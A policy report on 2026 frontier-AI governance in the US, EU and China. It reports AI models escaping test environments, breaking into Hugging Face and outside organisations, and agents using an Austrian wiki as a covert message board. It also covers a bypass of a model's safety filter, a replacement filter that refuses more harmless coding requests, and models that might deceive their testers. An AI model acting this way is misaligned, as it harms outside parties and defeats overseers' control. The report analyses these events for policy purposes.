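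Participation is voluntary. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a social media post in which the White House denied overseeing AI models and said "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. The administration said it was strengthening American cybersecurity with the industry's help.

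The NSA's threshold determines which models the government examines. The order doesn't specify a test result that would make a model too dangerous to release.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 9 June, before the agencies had finished designing the voluntary scheme, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous hacking requests.

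Three days later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop exporting both models and to deny access to foreign nationals anywhere, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Karen Freifeld of Reuters, Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. He relied on a rule that lets the Commerce Department confidentially tell a company that it now needs a licence to export an item. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the department's use of a military intelligence provision odd, and it was a narrow legal basis for withdrawing a product from the general public.

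The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Accounts conflict on how serious this was. Sources told Axios that the researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable identified some software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but its claim is specific enough for government testers to check.

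The government helped test Fable's safeguards before release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, new releases would essentially halt. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. The directive was issued through a much quicker and less formal process. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one.

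### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Lutnick had concluded that the safeguards were appropriate. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to the German broadcaster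 DW. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Fortune (2026) reported that in public he gave only a very vague account of the two weeks, saying they had gone into ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, its promises were a larger concession than the new filter, which barely reduced the danger because an attacker could have used one of those models instead. If Axios's sources are right, the filter mattered more.

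### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but was limiting it at the government's request, as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

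It is unclear what officials objected to. In the passage the Center for American Progress quotes, OpenAI says it showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities, but mentions no failed test or weak safeguard. If OpenAI changed anything in the 12 days before approval, neither it nor the government seems to have explained the change publicly.

Officials also restricted OpenAI over GPT-5.6, which suggests that they were at least partly worried about the models when they issued the export order against Anthropic. Considered alone, that order could have been retaliation, because the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February over the terms on which it could use Claude.

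### A framework nobody outside can read

A White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by its early August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House briefed selected companies on the framework but did not plan to publish it.

Public information about the framework comes mainly from people at the briefings, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments, limit staff access and log every use. Officials from various parts of the administration would review the models. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. Reviewing models at this stage makes the results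 more relevant to the final product, but it leaves little time to fix problems and does not address risks from a company's own use of a model during development.

The framework excludes open models, so it does not cover strong Chinese ones such as Kimi K3. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for these Chinese models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). An American company that published its weights would apparently also fall outside the framework. Smaller developers worry that closed models will gain an advantage by being "government-approved", according to Fortune (2026).

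The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records on the administration's pre-release review framework. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key records despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that the administration withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents. The group had also asked for records on the legal authority for the framework but received none.

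Keeping the hacking tests secret is reasonable because developers could otherwise train models to do well on them, but that doesn't justify keeping everything secret. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the benchmarks classified while publishing a computing or capability threshold, so that developers know whether the government will review their models.

### Whether this is licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The open questions include which models it covers, who has seen the framework, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner had already made the full argument for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where he is a vice president. He argues that other companies have to treat the government's requests as orders because it punished Anthropic.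 He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could use secret approvals to favour allies.

*What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the June order in practice created an involuntary preapproval regime. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, thought the administration was overreacting to predictable concerns because it had done nothing to prepare, and called its system "opaque, almost vibes-based".

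The administration can reasonably argue that its actions were legally consistent with Trump's disclaimer of licensing. The disclaimer appears only in the section on the voluntary scheme, and Lutnick acted under export control law, which has always involved licences. But in practice, a leading American developer that ignored a request to delay a release would be taking a large commercial risk. "Licensing" seems a fair description of how officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June, although two interventions in a fortnight are thin evidence of how they will treat other developers.

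### How much of a ceiling the practice implies

| Part of a ceiling | June order and framework | Anthropic's models | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Hacking, plus undefined "national security risks" | Use by foreign military intelligence | Not public |
| Level | A classified threshold for review; none known for release | "Unacceptable" risk, undefined | Not public |
| Who measures | The NSA for coverage, then various officials | Amazon, Anthropic and CAISI supplied evidence; Lutnick decided | The government, but not publicly which part |
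| What follows | Up to 30 days' voluntary access | Withdrawal, then return on conditions | A limited release for 12 days |

The United States showed that it could take a frontier model off the market within hours, while the EU's AI Office doesn't have to approve a model before release. But a European developer has to write down its criteria for accepting a risk. American officials have published no such criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether they would treat two equally dangerous models alike.

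It is hard to infer a level from what they did. Suppose the rule was that nobody may get past a model's safeguards to find software flaws. Then the weaker models in Anthropic's tests should have gone too, since they could find the same flaws without a bypass. Suppose instead that blocking 99% of attempts is enough. If attempts are independent, a user who tries 100 times has a

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

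or 63% chance of getting past the filter at least once. That might be tolerable if, as Anthropic says, the answers that slip through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. A ceiling would have to take account of both the number of attempts and the harm from each success, and Lutnick's published reasons cover neither.

The harm that the American controls target is an even bigger problem for a shared ceiling. Lutnick's letter aimed to keep Fable from particular foreigners, above all Chinese and Russian military intelligence. It would have barred a French doctor from using the model but not an American criminal in Ohio. China can hardly join an agreement that defines the risk as China having the technology. Dangerous hacking ability, which the NSA is supposed to measure, would be a better starting point because Chinese banks and power grids are vulnerable to it too. The June order's tests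 don't cover pathogens or loss of control.

American officials may well have a more consistent standard in the classified documents. If so, they could share part of it with the EU or China in confidential talks. Until they do, other governments can't match the American limit or check whether American companies stay within it.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The strictest frontier AI proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban two kinds of system, as Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise it:

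- AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so
- AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government"

The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had established rules and a review process. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. The department would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate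 death penalty".

The weak point of this categorical ban is its definition of superintelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The objection has merit because the best models already match or exceed most people at a broad range of cognitive tasks, so a court could find that the ban covers products already on sale. The second definition is closer to what people fear, but it would be much harder to test for, since a model that met it might deceive its testers.

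Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But Republicans control Congress and have struggled to agree on much milder rules, and Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight. RANE warned that even the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, an argument that applies more strongly to a ban that binds only Americans.

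Sanders and Casar's bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, along with export controls. China would presumably want the passage protecting the US government to cover its own government as well. The bill is unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

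## The dispute between Washington and Brussels over systemic-risk rules

The EU's systemic-risk rules mainly affect American companies, because most frontier AI developers are American. In April 2025 the Trump administration asked the EU to suspend the whole AI Act, including those rules, but nearly all its later complaints have been about other laws. It may start to object more to the systemic-risk rules, because the European Commission has been able to fine frontier developers since August 2026 and will probably open its first formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic.

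### Who signed the Code

The EU's Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety chapter deals with systemic risk. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta didn't sign at all.

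Joel Kaplan, Meta's global policy chief, had already said in February 2025 that the company would not sign the code as then drafted, according to Euronews (2025). When the final version came out in July, he said it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The code does go beyond the Act in its detail, since the Act doesn't mention risk tiers or safety margins. But without added detail, the code wouldn't help companies work out how to comply with the Act's vague duties.

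Meta still has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act. Its own safety framework includes a point at which it would stop development, so it evidently doesn't object to limits in principle. It may prefer a limit it can change without explaining itself to a regulator.

xAI's position is more interesting for a shared ceiling. The company said it supported AI safety but thought other parts of the Code would harm innovation, and it singled out the copyright rules as overreach. It accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk and refused the other two. If American developers found rules on systemic risk intolerable, one would expect the opposite. They do have a selfish reason to sign, because companies outside the Code can expect more scrutiny.

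No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories, although the Act covers Chinese companies that offer models in Europe.

### American objections, from the Code to the Google fine

The US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments in April 2025, while experts were still drafting the Code. According to The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), a Bloomberg report, the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and argued against adopting it in its current form. It also asked the EU to pause the phased introduction of the entire AI Act until it had addressed American concerns. The letter isn't public, and the draft also covered copyright and transparency, so it is unclear how much of the complaint concerned systemic risk.

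The Commission refused to back down, as Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported. In March, some of the European lawmakers who had shaped the AI Act had worried that the EU was considering weaker rules because of pressure from Trump and American companies, according to Fortune (2025). The final safety chapter kept its rule on acceptable risk, even if the drafters softened other parts.

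The dispute then moved into trade talks. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), published on 21 August, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not charge network usage fees, and both sides agreed not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions. The statement mentions EU laws on deforestation, carbon border charges and corporate sustainability, but not the AI Act. American negotiators could get laws they disliked into the text, so either they didn't try very hard with the AI Act or the EU refused to include it.

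The statement's provisions on AI chips could matter more for a three-way ceiling. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern", presumably China above all. An EU that helps enforce American chip restrictions will find it harder to act as a neutral go-between.

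Four days later Trump threatened tariffs and export restrictions against countries that target American technology companies. In the post that Butler (2025) quotes, he attacked "Digital Taxes, Digital Services Legislation, and Digital Markets Regulations". The last two phrases point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and its Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition. He didn't mention AI safety rules. A Commission spokeswoman replied that regulating economic activity on its own territory was the EU's "sovereign right", according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025).

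In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the office named several possible targets, including Siemens, Spotify and Mistral. Mistral is the only frontier developer on the list, and it had signed the same Code as its American competitors. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported the Commission's reply that its technology rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies". Later that month the United States banned five EU citizens from entering the country. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped design the Digital Services Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, EU Feuds on Digital Rules Set to Erupt in 2026* (2025).

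Relations improved for a few months in 2026. In March the American ambassador, Andrew Puzder, called for talks on non-tariff barriers, which the law firm Steptoe takes to mean the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. In April the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed that he was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission, "really for the first time ever". ITIF, a Washington technology think tank that quotes him in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), was already planning for those talks to fail.

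On 23 July the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act. Greer called it part of "an increasingly aggressive approach targeting U.S. technology firms" in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Trump announced a formal investigation of EU trade practices the next day. According to Soares, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

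| Date | American action | Main target | Aimed at frontier-model rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Letter to the Commission | The Code and the whole AI Act | Yes, among others |
| 21 August 2025 | Joint trade statement | Digital trade barriers | No |
| 25 August 2025 | Threat of tariffs and export restrictions | Digital taxes, platform and competition laws | No |
| December 2025 | Threat against European service companies | Lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives | Not specifically |
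| December 2025 | Entry bans on five EU citizens | Rules on online speech | No |
| July 2026 | Trade investigation | Fines on technology companies | No |

American officials may have cared less about the systemic-risk rules because the Commission couldn't fine American companies under them until August 2026. They may also have had less reason to object once most of the companies had signed the safety chapter. The first explanation predicts a louder protest than the second when the Commission fines a frontier developer, but the record so far doesn't show which is right.

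The trade deal is fragile enough for either side to use it as a threat. According to Steptoe, the European Parliament attached and later moderated conditions under which the deal expires in December 2029 and the EU will suspend it if the United States doesn't carry out its terms by the end of 2026.

### What the AI Omnibus delayed

The EU did delay part of the AI Act, though not the part that matters for frontier risk. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that people use in sensitive settings such as hiring or medical devices. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives the new dates:

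- 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems that stand alone
- 2 August 2028 for those built into products that the EU already regulates

The package also added a ban, effective from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown.

The duties on frontier models stayed in force, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, the date originally set in the Act.

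European companies had also complained about the high-risk rules, and the Omnibus did not grant the pause in everything that the American letter called for, so it should not be treated as a concession to that letter. The CEPA think tank describes broad acceptance in Brussels that regulation isn't helping innovation, alongside a fear of appearing to bow to outside pressure. The Omnibus suited both concerns because it relieved businesses across Europe and left the rules for the largest AI developers unchanged.

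### Powers and people

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the four articles of the AI Act that give the Commission its new powers. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or have experts do so, and demand access for that purpose. Under Article 93, it can order a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Article 101 covers fines.

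The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of

0.03 × €30 billion = €900 million

which is slightly more than the Google fine that set off the trade investigation.

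The Commission can also fine a company that refuses access to a model or gives false, incomplete or misleading answers. The duty to answer is therefore fairly strong, and it would be useful under any shared ceiling, since a government can't check compliance with a limit without honest information.

Before the Commission orders anything under Article 93, it normally holds a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments. The Commission can then make these binding. For example, a developer could offer to hold back any model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test. If the Commission accepted, the EU would have its first enforceable numerical limit, though only for one company. The dialogue would make this process slower than the American order against Anthropic in June.

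The Commission has few people for this work. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, with 34 in the compliance team and 38 in the safety team. About 40 more posts should become available across the two teams during 2027, but Soares notes that this depends on the EU budget. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that will use the new powers has 36 people, well short of the 100 that the chairs of the Code's drafting groups wanted.

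The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The whistleblower channel could help more than several extra officials, because the office otherwise depends heavily on what companies choose to write down. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

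### The summer incidents and the recall warning

In July 2026, days before the enforcement powers began, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board.

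The incidents involved loss of control and hacking, two of the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess. They also exposed a weakness in reporting. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Cornelißen says that more than 30 companies received requests, mostly companies that weren't already in informal contact with the office.

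On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the Austrian wiki. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires prompt reporting, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before they publicly confirmed it.

Regnier was blunter on 11 September, saying it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen thinks a recall is unlikely but notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned the possibility in connection with specific incidents.

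A recall would be an odd remedy for these incidents. The breaches happened during tests, and a developer whose model was removed from the European market could keep running the same tests in California. The threat of losing European customers might still persuade a company to secure its test environments, but the EU would then be using its power over sales to influence conduct unrelated to sales.

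By October the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered these documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't escape.

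In November, the Commission asked for more details, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*: how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That is a good question to ask early, because a risk limit does little good if nobody can tell what a model is doing.

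### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act applies to models that escape a test environment. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority.

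The Commission can reasonably answer that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. It would be strange to impose that duty and then exempt everything that happens during development. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

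But Article 55 applies to developers of models on the EU market, so the companies could argue that it covers a model's development only once that model is on sale. The answer may therefore depend on which models were involved. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already available in Europe when the test took place, OpenAI would have trouble making this argument. Its argument would be much stronger for an unreleased model.

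The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could also argue that it doesn't apply when a model breaks into a real company. But this exclusion seems to be for developers who deliberately test a system outside the laboratory, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic meant to test its models on other people's servers.

The Code is clearer than the Act, because signatories promise to proceed with development only if the systemic risks are acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. But the Code is voluntary, and it can't give the Commission powers that the Act doesn't. If the companies' lawyers are right, a developer could legally break its promise about internal testing.

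Some of the conduct also took place before 2 August, when the duties already applied but the power to fine had not yet taken effect. A company could therefore argue that a penalty for that conduct would be retroactive.

This dispute matters more for a shared ceiling than the size of any fine does. If the exemption covers these tests, the EU's binding rules apply only once a developer puts a model on the market. Loss of control can happen before then, and several leading developers already have stronger models than the ones they sell. A shared ceiling with the same gap would not cover the most capable models.

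### The position in December

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc's account of the report, the investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The Trump administration doesn't seem to have publicly attacked these requests, although it responded quickly to the Google fine. It may have some sympathy with them, since it restricted models from the same two companies in June and its own testing concentrates on hacking. But requests for information also burden companies much less than a fine does, so its silence is only weak evidence that it would tolerate enforcement. Its response to a formal investigation would be better evidence.

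Campaigners want the Commission to go further. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they also wanted the EU to be able to verify what developers report, such as computing power and test results. The second request is probably more important, because the most demanding duties currently depend on companies' own declarations.

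The EU has renewed its push for a global AI agreement. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU had failed to win Trump over but hoped the November midterm elections had weakened him. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global AI governance with the new majority. Congress could pass a statute that resembled the EU's rules, but the president negotiates trade deals and decides on most retaliation against foreign regulations, so a friendlier Congress wouldn't remove the threat of tariffs.

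### Does the EU regulate American companies by proxy?

American critics say the EU has few technology giants of its own, so it writes rules that sound neutral but mainly restrict American ones, and then collects the fines. ITIF (2026) makes this argument about the Digital Markets Act and calls its thresholds "reverse-engineered" to capture American companies. Trump has said such rules give Chinese companies "a complete pass".

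The charge that the EU is singling out American companies is weaker against the systemic-risk rules. Their main threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training, not on a company's nationality or revenue. Biden's order and California's law used the same kind of threshold but set it ten times higher. The EU's lower threshold catches more of the smaller developers in Europe and China, so the higher one would have been better suited to targeting the American leaders.

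Some evidence fits the charge. The EU postponed rules that would have burdened thousands of European businesses but kept those that apply to a few developers, most of them American, and the first two companies it is preparing to investigate are American. Both facts have an innocent explanation. The rules the EU kept concern the most dangerous models, and the two companies had disclosed serious incidents. Still, an American official who already distrusted the EU wouldn't find that very convincing.

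How the AI Office treats Chinese developers will be better evidence. Its powers apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Virkkunen said the first requests went to developers around the world, but the Commission hasn't published a list. Even completely fair enforcement would probably affect American companies more, because a recall would work on OpenAI's closed models but not on the open-weight models that many Chinese companies release. Fines would work against both kinds of developer, provided a Chinese company had enough business in Europe for the EU to force it to pay.

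The EU replies that anyone who wants to sell in its market has to meet its safety standards. This is ordinary practice. American regulators inspect Indian factories that make medicines for American patients, and few people would call that regulating India. A developer that finds the AI Act too burdensome can stay out of the EU market and give up the revenue.

In 2025 the Commission defended its right to regulate activity "on our territory". That argument works well for models on sale in Europe, but less well for training runs or security tests in San Francisco, which is outside EU territory. If the Commission penalised a company for how it tests an unreleased model there, American officials could fairly say that it was regulating research in the United States.

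The Commission could answer that the effects reached Europe, as they did in Graz. This seems a better justification than market access, because an escaped agent can break into a European server even if its developer has no European customers. But if a developer left the European market, the AI Office would have no practical way to enforce its rules against it. The EU would then need the US government to supervise the tests, and the dispute over digital rules has made that help harder to get.

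## China's new organisation and its warnings about loss of control in 2026

In July 2026 China launched an international AI organisation, and in November the Communist Party's theory journal warned that frontier models were showing signs of escaping human constraints. The organisation has no power to limit risk, and China doesn't yet appear to have a law that limits it.

### Who joined WAICO

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed when it launched its 2025 Action Plan. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural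 development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37:

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Joined soon after |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
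| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The United States, all the EU countries, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India are missing from the list. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that followed the signing, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many of the governments that stayed out had at least heard the offer. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, thinks the EU will never want to join because it already has binding rules of its own.

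Hardly any WAICO member besides China has a company near the frontier. A risk ceiling adopted by WAICO would therefore constrain Chinese developers and almost nobody else, which gives China little reason to propose one. The other members might have more reason to want a ceiling, because many of them will rely on Chinese models. Veronika Blablová, an expert quoted in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), cites studies that found it easier to get past the safeguards of some leading Chinese models than those of comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing.

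### What the agreement lets WAICO do

Article 2 of the agreement includes "collectively" addressing AI risks among WAICO's purposes, but the functions in Article 3 are mostly about development. As Magliveras sets them out, WAICO is to:

- match supply with demand among its members
- help members build up their AI capacity
- align development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- encourage scientific cooperation and a shared open-source ecosystem
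- promote global governance of AI, in line with the UN's work
- cooperate with other international organisations

All of this covers only civilian AI. The third function is the most useful for a shared ceiling, because a common technical standard could include a common test, such as one measuring how much a model helps someone grow a pathogen. But none of the functions involves setting a limit on risk, inspecting a developer or deciding what happens to a dangerous model.

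The Chinese government seems to want WAICO to impose few limits on its members. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) that WAICO is a platform for exchange and cooperation, and that joining won't place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. The United States used very similar language at the UN in 2025, when it promised to resist "unnecessary restrictions".

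WAICO has two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and decides by consensus. If it can't reach consensus, it can adopt a decision with the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. The Chinese government said in November that WAICO had 38 members. With that membership, the quorum would be 26, and a decision could pass with 18 votes, fewer than half of the membership.

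The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, so WAICO could start out even smaller. Magliveras points out that with three members, two would be a quorum and a single vote in favour could pass a decision, presumably if the other member abstained. A risk standard adopted this way would have the backing of only one country.

He also suggests that WAICO could produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. This seems optimistic for an organisation whose founder promises no unnecessary constraints. A working group on testing is a more realistic possibility. The Council can create subsidiary bodies and grant observer status to any non-member state, so American and European experts could take part without their governments joining. There is no public sign that China plans such a group.

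WAICO would need tighter funding rules if it ever assessed models. Its members pay annual contributions based on the classes that the Universal Postal Union uses, and it may also accept money from companies and individuals. The Council must approve these outside contributions, and they must not distort WAICO's purposes, but a developer could still help pay for the body that assessed its models.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). A member can leave WAICO by giving at least a year's notice.

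Experts disagree about how much influence WAICO will have. Blablová sees it mostly as a framework for what China already does with individual countries. Xi has promised training for developing countries, cooperation centres in other regions and an AI weather-warning system. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, also quoted by CEIAS, is more worried, because organisations that train officials and set technical standards gradually shape what other countries regard as best practice. Both could be right. If China adopted a serious safety standard at home, WAICO would be a good way to spread it, but WAICO is unlikely to develop one itself.

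### The Qiushi essay

Qiushi is the theory journal of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and it often publishes Xi's speeches. Officials read it to learn how the leadership thinks and what they can safely say. Its essays have no legal force, and those by less senior authors carry much less weight than Xi's speeches. Still, its editors are unlikely to print a claim about human survival that they expect the leadership to dislike.

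On 16 November it published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on meeting the practical challenges of global AI governance. The journal doesn't give the author's position. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints. Qing adds that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI would rapidly become more capable, it might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

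According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the American researcher Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post adds that some Chinese readers take the key phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, and that some people may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

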